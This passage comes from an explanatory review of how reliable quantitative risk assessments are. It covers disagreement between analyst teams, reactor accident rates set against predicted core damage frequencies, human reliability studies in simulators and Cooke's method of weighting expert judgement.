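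$$10 \times 0.03 \times 0.00001 \times 0.00003 = 9 \times 10^{-11} \text{ per year}$$

or once in 11 billion years. The reviewers' own figures ranged from 1 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a factor of five million. All three inputs are human errors, which the reviewers found very hard to estimate. For the old wagon alone, their probabilities ranged from one in a million to 3 in 100. An AND gate multiplies the disagreements along with the probabilities. It also treats the errors as independent, although one hurried crew might make all three.

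The "six orders" in Rae and colleagues' summary probably come from this case. Their summary describes teams using the same source data to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release, but in this case reviewers were correcting someone else's figures for a wagon bursting. The consultant who supplied the factory's original data objected that some of the reviewers' frequencies were unrealistic and that existing data probably could not support them.

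This accident also contributed only 0.02% of the total risk in the original assessment. A leaking flange and a collision with a different wagon made up 99.8%. The reviewers' frequencies for those two differed by factors of 10 and 50 respectively, so the spread in the total was much smaller than the record figure suggests. However, whether the wagon exchange is negligible was also in dispute. If the highest estimate is right, it happens about 200 times as often as the original assessment said the other collision does, and it releases the same 54 tonnes.

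### What disagreement proves

In the second round, at least one estimate for the truck arm must have been wrong by a factor of about 120 (the square root of 14,000) or more. The best team may have been nearly right, but a regulator normally receives only one assessment and cannot tell where it falls in the spread. A plant could therefore pass or fail depending on whom its owners hired.

Even when estimates are inexact, honest error ranges should overlap. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which they did not. Each team gave an error range much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates, so the analysts were too confident as well as inconsistent.

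A better reply is that large errors need not change the decision. The ASSURANCE teams all found that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit on accidents with many deaths. The limit allows an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, and the teams' figures for that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. But the coordinators had invented an unusually dense population around the plant to bring out differences. With a tenth as many people, the same calculations would have given roughly 2 to 200 deaths, and the teams would have disagreed about whether the plant was acceptable.

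The teams used different methods, whereas Aven and Heide's reliability criterion concerns different people using the same one. The exercises therefore show that QRA as a general practice is unreliable, but not whether a single, strictly prescribed method would be. If an authority made everybody use the same definitions, formulas and failure data, much of the spread would disappear.

### Why agreement proves less

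Teams that use the same prescribed data can agree and still be wrong. Analysts most often take the frequency of an accident from a list of generic failure frequencies, which are average rates for a type of equipment. The Netherlands uses such a list in deciding what may be built near hazardous plants. If every team takes a tank's failure rate from the same list, comparing their assessments can't reveal that the rate is wrong, so someone has to check its source. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006) uses a historical review to evaluate the credibility and validity of the Dutch figures, then sets out how to revise and update them.

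In the second round of ASSURANCE, three of the six teams gave the same frequency for the bursting of a pressurised tank, 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year. All three had started from the same rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per tank and multiplied it by the two tanks in use. Their matching answers therefore count as one piece of evidence, which is no stronger than the data behind that rate.

The ASSURANCE teams' sources included a Dutch handbook from 1999, a 1982 study of six industrial sites in the Rijnmond area of the Netherlands, and a 1974 survey of pressure vessels built to high standards and their relevance to nuclear reactors. A failure rate from unusually well-built vessels would be too low for ordinary ones, and every team that used it would be wrong by the same factor. Attia and Sinha describe a similar mismatch. The model they applied to the offshore platform used failure rates from refineries and petrochemical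 plants, and the underlying database did not cover offshore equipment. If several analysts ran that model and got the same results, their agreement would not be evidence of how often equipment fails at sea.

Common data still help regulators treat similar plants consistently, because the verdicts don't depend on which handbook each owner's consultants preferred. But they also remove the disagreement from which a regulator might have learned that the numbers were poor.

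### Whether the rankings agree

Even without relying on the totals, defenders of QRA can argue that teams agree on which accidents are more likely, which is what an engineer needs to set priorities. ASSURANCE gives this argument some support. In the first round, four of the six teams that calculated frequencies gave the ship unloading arm the highest frequency. In the second round all six did, although their estimates for it still ranged from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻³ per year.

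The teams agreed less about which accidents were least likely. In the first round, one team's figure for the 10-inch pipe was six times lower than its figure for the bursting of a truck's tank, although Lauridsen and colleagues report that all six teams ranked the tank accident as the least likely. In the second round, the team that raised its estimate for the tank accident 600-fold moved it from last place to fourth of eleven.

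These rankings also cover only how often an accident happens. An engineer deciding what to fix first needs to know how much harm it would do as well, and the teams disagreed widely about that. At the food factory, the same two accidents dominated both the original assessment and the average of the reviewers' versions, but the reviewers had all started with the same model, which probably explains some of that agreement. The reviewers also gave weight to several accidents that the original had treated as negligible. Even a correct ranking can't show whether a plant meets a numerical target.

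The ASSURANCE team that did not use frequencies ranked the bursting of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, because only one or two independent failures would be enough to cause it. Lauridsen and colleagues side with the teams that used frequencies, since counting safeguards doesn't show how strong each one is.

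## Predictions compared with the accident record

Independent teams can agree on a figure and all be wrong, so a more direct test is to compare assessments with actual accidents. Few researchers have attempted this. Some have examined whether the usual methods find the causes of accidents, and others whether accidents are as rare as analysts predicted.

### Causes that the methods miss

A quantitative risk assessment gives no frequency for an accident that was missed when the hazards were listed. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from an accident databank. They judged which of the contributing causes four standard methods would have found in an analysis of the whole plant. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)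 covers deviations from the intended process, such as too much flow. Failure mode and effects analysis covers the ways each component can fail, action error analysis covers errors in the operators' tasks, and the management oversight and risk tree covers organisational failings.

The methods would have found an estimated 55% of the contributors. The share was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for causes in management and the handling of information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreading of the process state were the hardest to find.

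Suokas and Pyy judged what the methods would have found when they already knew what had gone wrong. Analysts without that knowledge would probably miss more. Rae and colleagues describe the study as a comparison of real hazard analyses with the accidents of the following years, which would have been stronger evidence. However, an analysis that misses one contributor may still help prevent the accident, because finding another cause may be enough to prompt a repair.

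Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared the findings of HAZOP and work safety analysis with actual accidents. Both methods produced a lot of information useful for preventing accidents, but both had obvious gaps. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the fact that analysts search by rules of thumb and no step in the procedure guarantees a complete search.

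Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, examined method statements from three British projects. A method statement sets out how a contractor's workers will do a job. The study compared the hazards listed in the statements with those the contractor should have identified from current knowledge. At best, the statements covered 89.9% of the hazards on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway and general construction. No more than 6.7% of the statements were complete.

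The last figure is consistent with the first. If a job has 25 hazards and the writer has a 90% chance of listing each one, only about 7% of statements will list them all. The study compared the statements with existing knowledge, so every hazard it counted was one that somebody in the industry already understood. It can't show how many hazards nobody had thought of, and it did not follow the projects to see which omissions led to injuries.

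Later work suggests that the problem persists. Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) report that construction workers still fail to recognise many hazards, and Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call identifying hazards and scenarios the weakest link in risk assessment. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP, fault trees and standard probabilistic assessment are old tools whose assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete, now that plants depend on computers and people do different work in them. That fits the Finnish results, where the methods did best on equipment failures.

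These percentages cannot be converted into an error in a risk figure, because one missed hazard may contribute more to the risk than many others combined. Testing the predicted frequencies requires comparing them with a count of accidents.

### Raju's test of reactor predictions

There have been several meltdowns among the hundreds of reactors that have run for decades, although any single reactor will probably never melt down. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) uses this record to test the core damage frequencies that manufacturers advertise.

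By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counted eight accidents at commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), then Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three reactors at Fukushima in Japan (2011). That is about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years, or 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

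The predictions were for three reactor designs offered to India. Areva predicted a core damage frequency of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for its EPR, and Westinghouse predicted 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000. India's nuclear operator gave 10⁻⁷ for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, though Raju could not find the assessment behind that number.

The simplest version of the test assumes that accidents are independent and that every reactor has the same constant rate λ. Before looking at the record, it treats all values of λ as equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability density for λ after *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years:

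$$P(\lambda \mid n) = \frac{T(\lambda T)^n e^{-\lambda T}}{n!}$$

The probability that the true rate is no higher than a predicted rate λ₀ is the area under this curve from zero to λ₀. When λ₀*T* is small, the area is very nearly

$$\frac{(\lambda_0 T)^{n+1}}{(n+1)!}$$

If a fleet had the accident rate advertised for the EPR, the expected number of accidents by 2012, λ₀*T*, would be 0.0108. With *n* = 8, the formula gives 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

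| Reactor | Accidents expected by 2012 at the predicted rate | Probability that the true rate is this low | The same, if safety has improved over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 0.011 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| AP1000 | 0.008 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Kudankulam | 0.0015 | 1 × 10⁻³¹ | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause, so they were hardly independent. Counting them as one accident raises the EPR's probability only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. For the last column, Raju assumed that the accident rate fell exponentially, by up to a factor of 50, as the industry gained experience. Raju also tried assuming that French reactors are twice as safe as the rest. The probability was negligible in every version, and Raju concluded that the record is "overwhelming evidence that the methodology of probabilistic risk assessment is seriously flawed".

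The arithmetic is right, but the test doesn't support the whole conclusion. Areva's figure was for the EPR, and none of the eight accidents happened in one. The calculation rules out an average rate below one in a million for the *existing* fleet, which Areva never claimed. Allowing for improvement doesn't solve this problem. Even if safety has improved by the full factor of 50, fitting the curve to eight accidents gives a present rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, some 60 times the EPR's figure. The choice of 50 therefore assumes from the start that the new designs are not a thousand times safer than the old average.

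Even so, the manufacturer's figure for the EPR can be right only if the reactor is more than 700 times safer than the historical average. The evidence for an improvement that large comes from the same kind of analysis whose accuracy is in question.

### What counts as an accident

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) is the NRC's reply to critics who cited the accident record after Fukushima. It collects other estimates of the same kind, including those of Cochran, of Kaiser, and of Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence. The estimates differ mostly because their authors counted different things.

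| Estimate | Accidents counted | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11, including some at early and experimental reactors | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Raju | 8 meltdowns at commercial reactors | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6, after dropping doubtful cases | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | 4: Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kaiser, 2012 | 3, with Fukushima as one | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

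*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) likewise reports three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The choice of definition changes the result by a factor of about four, so it can't explain a gap of a factor of several hundred.

Definitions matter more when the gap between predictions and the accident record is smaller. Some assessments count the core as damaged once the water falls below the top of the fuel, which at Three Mile Island happened about 40 minutes before any fuel melted. A count of meltdowns could therefore leave out events that an assessment would include. A count of accidents could also include events that an assessment would leave out. Raju lists Three Mile Island among five accidents with a large release of radioactivity, while Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC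 commissioner, reports no large early releases in the United States.

One way to get around the small numbers is to study lesser events as well. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, built a database with more than three times as many accidents as studies that relied on the official international severity scale. This gives a much better basis for estimating how often accidents happen. It helps less with the worst cases, because damage varies so much between events. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* rates Fukushima as more severe than all other events combined.

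### Old reactors and new ones

The NRC's main objection is that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Apostolakis illustrated the mistake with American presidents. Four were assassinated in 211 years, or 0.019 a year, which is 48 times a firefighter's annual risk of death. That figure would be a poor estimate for a modern president, because the Secret Service has changed since 1865. Reactors have changed too. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules on emergency cooling water, operator training, staffing and many other areas.

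Location and design also matter. Siu and colleagues report assessments of American boiling water reactors that range from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a factor of 20. Among the record-based estimates they list, Gallucci's is 3 × 10⁻⁴ for coastal sites worldwide and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for inland American sites. Grouping reactors can mislead, though, because the rate is bound to look high if an analyst picks the group after seeing where the accident happened. Cochran got 2 × 10⁻³ for boiling water reactors with certain older types of containment, and all three accidents in that group were at Fukushima.

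The objection is sound but needs a limit, because every serious accident leads to reforms, and so every accident can be dismissed as belonging to the past. It therefore matters how much the reforms achieved. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), on Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk assessment, reports that the rate of nuclear "events", most of them small, fell more than fourfold after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This is a real improvement, but far less than 700-fold. The NRC can also point to a fall in calculated core damage frequencies since the 1990s, but Siu and colleagues attribute this partly to plant changes and partly to changes in the models, so it can't show by itself how much safer the plants became.

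Comparing American assessments with American experience would be a fairer test than Raju's. The country's light water reactors had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years. From this, Apostolakis calculated a mean rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. The assessments of 61 current reactors average 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, below that mean but well inside the range. At the assessed average, the fleet would have had about a one in six chance of at least one accident, so Three Mile Island is not strong evidence against the assessments. It does not show that they are accurate either, because exactly one accident would be about twice as probable if the true rate were ten times higher.

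Siu and colleagues also object that these assessments "do not make predictions". They compare them with the odds on a pair of dice, where seven is the most likely total but the next throw may not be seven. Many throws can still test the odds, and a gambler who saw double six come up in half of a thousand throws would stop trusting them. Siu and colleagues add up the plant figures to get a 5% chance of core damage somewhere in the United States within ten years, if nothing changes. If that figure is wrong, a long enough accident record would show it. One decade without core damage would not, since even the calculated rate from the 1990s, which was twice as high, gives a 90% chance of such a decade.

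### Fukushima and the missing row

A simpler reason early assessments gave low estimates is that they left out whole classes of accident. WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, gave no numerical estimates for core damage from earthquakes or from fires and floods inside the plant. In March of that year, workers using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to foam insulation, and the fire spread through the control cables. Analysts built detailed fire models only after that fire.

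At Fukushima, the missing class was large tsunamis. According to Rae and colleagues, the plant was designed for a wave of 5.7 metres, although modelling had suggested that one of 15.7 metres was credible. The wave on 11 March 2011 was 14 metres high. The earthquake that caused it had already cut the plant off from the grid. The wave flooded the backup generators, so the pumps stopped and three reactors melted down.

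Raju uses the generators to show what the omission does to the arithmetic. The site had 13. Suppose that each has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year and that they fail independently. The probability that exactly 12 fail is

$$13 \times 0.1^{12} \times 0.9 \approx 10^{-11}$$

or about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 in one afternoon. If, purely for illustration, a wave of that size arrives once in 1,000 years, the right figure for losing the generators is near 10⁻³, a hundred million times higher. Better data on the generators would have changed nothing, because almost all of the risk was in a row that the table didn't have.

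Slides by Sornette give the plant's theoretical core damage frequency as 10⁻⁷ and attribute this figure to the exclusion of external events and to low quality. A figure that covers only internal failures should never be used as the total, and 10⁻⁷ looks like a total to anyone who hasn't read the assessment's scope.

The tsunami was foreseeable, even though the earthquake was larger than experts had thought possible on that fault. The utility had considered higher sea walls and rejected them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the managers feared that visible new defences would suggest that nuclear power was unsafe. The EPR and AP1000 figures include external hazards, so they can't be excused on the grounds that they left such hazards out. It is uncertain how well their analysts estimated the largest floods and earthquakes, because local records of such events are short.

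### The space shuttle

NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger on the 25th in 1986 and Columbia on the 113th in 2003. That loss rate is high enough to test some estimates of the risk. In an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. In a 1995 assessment, the contractor SAIC estimated the chance at about 1 in 145.

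| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Probability of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 145 | 0.9 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |

The accident record shows that the managers' figure was badly wrong, but it can't show whether the formal assessment was more accurate than the engineers' judgement, which was available earlier and cost much less.

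The average of one loss in 68 flights does not show how the shuttle's risk changed over time. When the programme ended in 2011, Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA used the final risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights, given the state of the shuttle at the time. They estimated the chance of losing the shuttle at roughly 1 in 10 per flight for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, and the main improvements came after the two accidents. At 1 in 10, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss would have been about 8%. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may overstate the early shuttle's risk.

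The analysts already knew about the booster seals that destroyed Challenger and the foam that fatally damaged Columbia, so these are not predictions that came true. The exercise does support the objection to pooling. Apostolakis asks his audience to imagine an astronaut preparing to fly after five missions, one of which failed. The failure rate is one in five whichever mission it was, but if the first failed and the next four went well, the astronaut can take some comfort from the repairs. If the fifth failed, nobody yet knows whether the repairs worked.

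### Parts that fail often enough to count

Components such as pumps and valves are the best place to compare estimates with experience, because they fail much more often than reactors melt, and one valve is more like another than one plant is like another. In a series of studies, the NRC has used operating records to estimate the reliability of components and whole safety systems. Siu and colleagues report that the component estimates generally agreed with the values in earlier risk assessments. The system estimates were reasonably consistent for four of the five types compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth.

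Some early errors were on the cautious side. The first assessments relied on expert judgement to estimate how often initiating events occur, and these estimates were higher than the frequencies later calculated from experience.

This is the most favourable evidence on accuracy in the record, but the test is an easy one because analysts take component failure rates from operating experience, so later experience ought to agree. Rae and colleagues do not count the NRC's studies as stand-alone evidence of accuracy, because their results become inputs to larger assessments. That seems a little strict for the system studies. A system's reliability depends on how its parts are connected and whether they fail together, so agreement at that level is some evidence for the fault trees as well as the data.

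New equipment has no such history to draw on. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, Boeing estimated that its lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Raju notes that it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, and the fleet had to stop flying. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The estimated rate was probably too low by a factor of hundreds.

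### From a fleet to a single assessment

The clearest failures in the record are the managers' shuttle figure and Boeing's battery figure. Both were too low by factors of hundreds or more, and in both cases many flights shared one design. An owner or a country with a handful of reactors has no comparable record to check a prediction against. Raju points out that the safety record India's nuclear industry has called impeccable amounted to 394 reactor-years. Even if Indian reactors suffered core damage at a rate of once per 1,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the world average, they would have had a 67% chance of running that long without an accident.

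A single accident is weak evidence about whether a plant's assessment was any good, because an unlikely event may have occurred. The accident's causes can be more informative, since investigators could check whether the original assessment included that sequence of failures, what probability the analysts gave each step and which dependencies they missed. Crawford, whom Rae and colleagues cite, found that in the few cases where such a comparison was possible, the accidents came from causes that the analysts had never quantified. Such comparisons are rare because accident reports seldom refer back to the risk assessment. Beer, for example, reviewed 609 reports on aircraft accidents and incidents and could confirm common-cause failures in 11% of them, but the reports did not show whether anyone had allowed for those failures beforehand.

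## Controlled tests of human error estimates and expert judgement

Many of the inputs to a QRA are judgements, including most of the probabilities that an operator will make a mistake. The food factory reviewers' estimates of one such probability differed by a factor of 30,000, and nobody could say whose was closest. Researchers can test such estimates in a simulator by putting real operators through the same emergency and counting the failures.

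### Predicting what reactor crews will do

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a QRA that estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. In one common type of method, the analyst starts with a basic error probability and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, time pressure and unclear instructions. In another, the analyst describes the ways a crew could go wrong, and experts judge how likely each one is.

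NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared such predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts submitted 14 analyses covering 15 possible failures. The crews faced easy and hard versions of two accidents, a burst steam generator tube and a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators. They did not know the scenarios beforehand. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not see the predictions, and the group assessing the predictions learned the results only after finishing its review.

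In the easy version of the burst tube, every crew identified and isolated the damaged steam generator. In the hard version, some of the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing, and 7 of the 14 crews failed to do so. In the hard version of the water loss, two of the three level gauges were faulty. Under the written procedure, crews had to start emergency cooling once two levels fell below 12%, but the faulty gauges would never read that low. Seven of the ten crews with usable data started cooling too late, and two of the three that started in time did so for the wrong reason.

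The analysts disagreed widely about the same tasks. Even after excluding the highest and lowest predictions for each task, the probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the burst tube and a little over 10 for the water loss. Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One team gave a failure probability of 0.025 for a task at which every crew failed. It had assumed that crews would understand the situation once they had opened the right procedure. Other teams described the difficulties correctly but still gave a low probability.

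No method was consistently cautious, although regulators often assume that certain simple methods give a safe upper limit. Some predictions were too pessimistic. All seven crews that started emergency cooling late still did so before the core would have been damaged. Most teams had predicted more failures because they applied a standard rule that one failure makes the next more likely. The rule makes sense for two pumps with a shared defect, but a crew can notice that the plant is getting worse and change its mind.

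Fourteen crews are too few to test small probabilities. If none of them fails, the NRC's 90% range for the true failure probability runs from 0.0001 to 0.13. The study could therefore reveal optimistic predictions for hard tasks, but could not show whether a prediction of 0.001 was right. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability was below 0.001 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, by the formula used earlier for accident-free years. The setting was also slightly artificial, because the crews were one operator short and worked from screens instead of their usual control panels.

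### Different analysts using the same method

At Halden, all but one of the methods had a single team, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), nine teams applied four methods, with two or three teams on each. Four crews from an American plant worked in their plant's own training simulator, and the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers.

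| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Stop the main coolant pumps and start a backup pump after losing cooling water | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst steam generator within 40 minutes in a complicated accident | 3 of 4 |
| Start emergency cooling after losing the feed water | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst steam generator in a standard accident | 0 of 3 |

Most teams ranked the tasks in roughly the right order, although teams using three of the four methods appeared to underestimate the hardest one. The predictions for each task varied by a factor of 10 to 30, except for the easiest, where two outliers raised this to about 1,000. Teams using the same method were usually within a factor of 10 of each other. This agreement was better than at Halden, perhaps because of the plant visits or because some analysts had learned from the earlier study.

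Some of the agreement was superficial, because teams with similar totals disagreed about whether a crew was more likely to misjudge the situation or to make a mistake in carrying out the right action. A plant might address the first problem with better training and the second with simpler controls, so similar totals could lead to different changes. Such disagreement weakens the case for using QRA as a design aid, as well as the case for its accuracy.

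The analysts' choices also had large effects. For one task, one team counted 14 steps at which the crew could slip and another counted two. In one method, changing a time estimate from 7 to 9 minutes could make the difference between a failure probability of 0.01 and certain failure. Yet the teams' time estimates for the complicated burst-tube task were 15 minutes and more than 40 minutes. The team that estimated 15 minutes had misunderstood the task. The crews took from 34 minutes to over an hour.

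Forester and colleagues concluded that every method needed better guidance on describing how a task could go wrong, particularly how crews think during complicated accidents. But at Halden, the methods with the most detailed accounts of crew behaviour did not consistently produce better probabilities, because analysts had no reliable way to turn those accounts into numbers.

### Cooke's classical model

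Many questions can't be tested in a simulator, so analysts have to ask experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, a form of expert elicitation that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or will learn them later. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the procedure.

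For each quantity, the expert gives a range as three values, which the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into the intervals in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

**Score calibration.** The analysts count the shares *s* of true answers that actually fell into each interval and calculate

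$$r = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where *N* is the number of test questions. A larger *r* means a worse fit. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would get an *r* at least this large by bad luck, which analysts approximate with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

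An expert who gives enormous ranges could be well calibrated but useless. The information score is therefore higher for narrower ranges, measured against a background distribution that covers all the experts' answers. It does not depend on whether the ranges contain the true values.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

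Suppose three engineers answer ten test questions about valves. The calibration scores below follow from the formula, and the information scores are invented.

| Engineer | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 69% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 31% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | under 1% |

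C gave the narrowest ranges, but only four of the ten true answers fell inside them, when about nine should have. On the real question, whether a new type of valve will stick more than once in 1,000 uses, A puts the chance at 20%, B at 2% and C at 1%. If the cut-off removes C, the combined answer is 0.69 × 20% + 0.31 × 2%, or about 14%. Equal weights for all three would give about 8%.

In practice, calibration matters far more than information because it varies so much. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. The best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 12 of the studies, the weighted combination was the same as the best expert's assessment.

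### Whether the test questions predict anything else

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe dispute that good answers to test questions show whom to trust on the real question. According to *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), Bolger and Rowe argue that the scores mostly reflect skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about valves but admits it by giving wide ranges can outscore a specialist whose best guesses are closer to the truth but whose ranges are too narrow. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why good calibration would not carry over to the real question.

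Cooke's reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), also objects that the critics ignored a large body of public data on how experts have performed. Bolger and Rowe say in the subtitle of *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that "only experimental evidence" will settle the value of unequal weights.

The data partly support Cooke. When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. That is an easy test, so they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting still did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the two approaches were equally good.

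Performance weighting scored higher because it produced narrower ranges. On the new questions, the performance-weighted answers had about three quarters of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones but twice the information score, so the product of the two scores was higher. Narrower ranges may suit a designer who needs a usable estimate, but they are less suitable for a regulator checking a safety limit, who has more to fear from a range that is too narrow.

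Performance weighting also improved single best estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved on the average of the experts' own medians by 43%, while the median of the equally weighted distribution improved on it by 29%.

Earlier tests gave weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke argues that this test is biased. In his example, one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of landing heads and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the combined probability of heads rises to 0.68, so the combination predicts the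 missing tail badly. The objection is sound, but the example also shows how much a weight can depend on one question when there are only about ten.

None of these tests settles the dispute, because even the held-out questions have known answers. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the answers to the questions experts are actually consulted on rarely become known. Skill seems to carry over from one answerable question to another in the same field, but it is a further assumption that it carries over to estimating the frequency of an accident nobody has seen. The method also takes a lot of work, and Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

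### When experts deserve extra weight

Rae and Alexander ask why an expert should be better than anyone else at estimating the risk of a major accident, and they describe three advantages an expert might have.

One advantage experts can have is private information, such as knowing how often similar equipment has failed. This helps little with rare accidents, because there are too few past cases to know about. Even insurance underwriters estimating death rates, which they dealt with at work, did only slightly better than lay people. When nobody yet knows the answer, the advantage disappears, but experts still give narrower ranges than lay people. Experts also get no feedback on their estimates of rare events, so they do not improve with experience.

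The second advantage is knowledge of causes, which lets a civil engineer calculate whether a bridge will hold a load that no bridge of that design has carried. This advantage is greatest when a few physical laws from one field determine the outcome, and smallest when nobody is sure what the model should include. Rae and Alexander illustrate this by contrasting predictions of how carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature with predictions of how governments will respond to climate change.

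The third is general skill at forecasting. A large forecasting tournament identified people who were unusually good at it, but most of its questions were about news and politics, so they may just have known more about current affairs. Such forecasters can only be identified by their record, and nobody has a record of predicting reactor meltdowns.

Expert judgement therefore deserves special weight mainly for well-understood, local mechanisms. At the imaginary chemical plant, a pump engineer can explain how dirty water would jam both pumps. The engineer has no comparable basis for saying that the vessel will burst once in 150,000 years, because that figure also depends on maintenance, management and causes that nobody has listed.

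### Simple and elaborate ways to combine opinions

Asking several experts helps because the average of their estimates is never further from the true value than the experts are on average, and it is closer whenever their estimates fall on both sides of the true value. Suppose two experts say 100 and 200. If the true value is 160, their errors are 60 and 40, but the average of their estimates, 150, is wrong by only 10. If the true value is 250, both experts are too low, and the average is wrong by 100, which equals the average of their errors (150 and 50).

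In 1989, Clemen reviewed twenty years of evidence and found that a simple average was often the best choice, so more complicated methods need to do better than that. Rae and Alexander cite a review of more than thirty papers that estimated shipping risks by feeding expert opinions into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Most of the papers claimed greater objectivity or less bias, but none showed greater accuracy. Rae and Alexander found the same lack of evidence for neural networks, "fuzzy" methods and a popular technique based on comparing options in pairs. They worry that complexity makes an estimate look more trustworthy and hides the assumptions behind it.

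Their conclusion that no complicated processing has shown an advantage is too broad if it covers performance weights, which did better in 26 of 33 studies. It is more convincing for methods whose advocates have never compared the results with known answers.

Even "simple averaging" requires choosing a type of average, and the choice matters for rare events. If one expert estimates an accident's frequency at 10⁻³ per year and another at 10⁻⁷, the ordinary average is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, almost entirely because of the first expert. The geometric average, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is 10⁻⁵, lower by a factor of 50. Accident records are unlikely to show which average is better.

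### Events that have never happened

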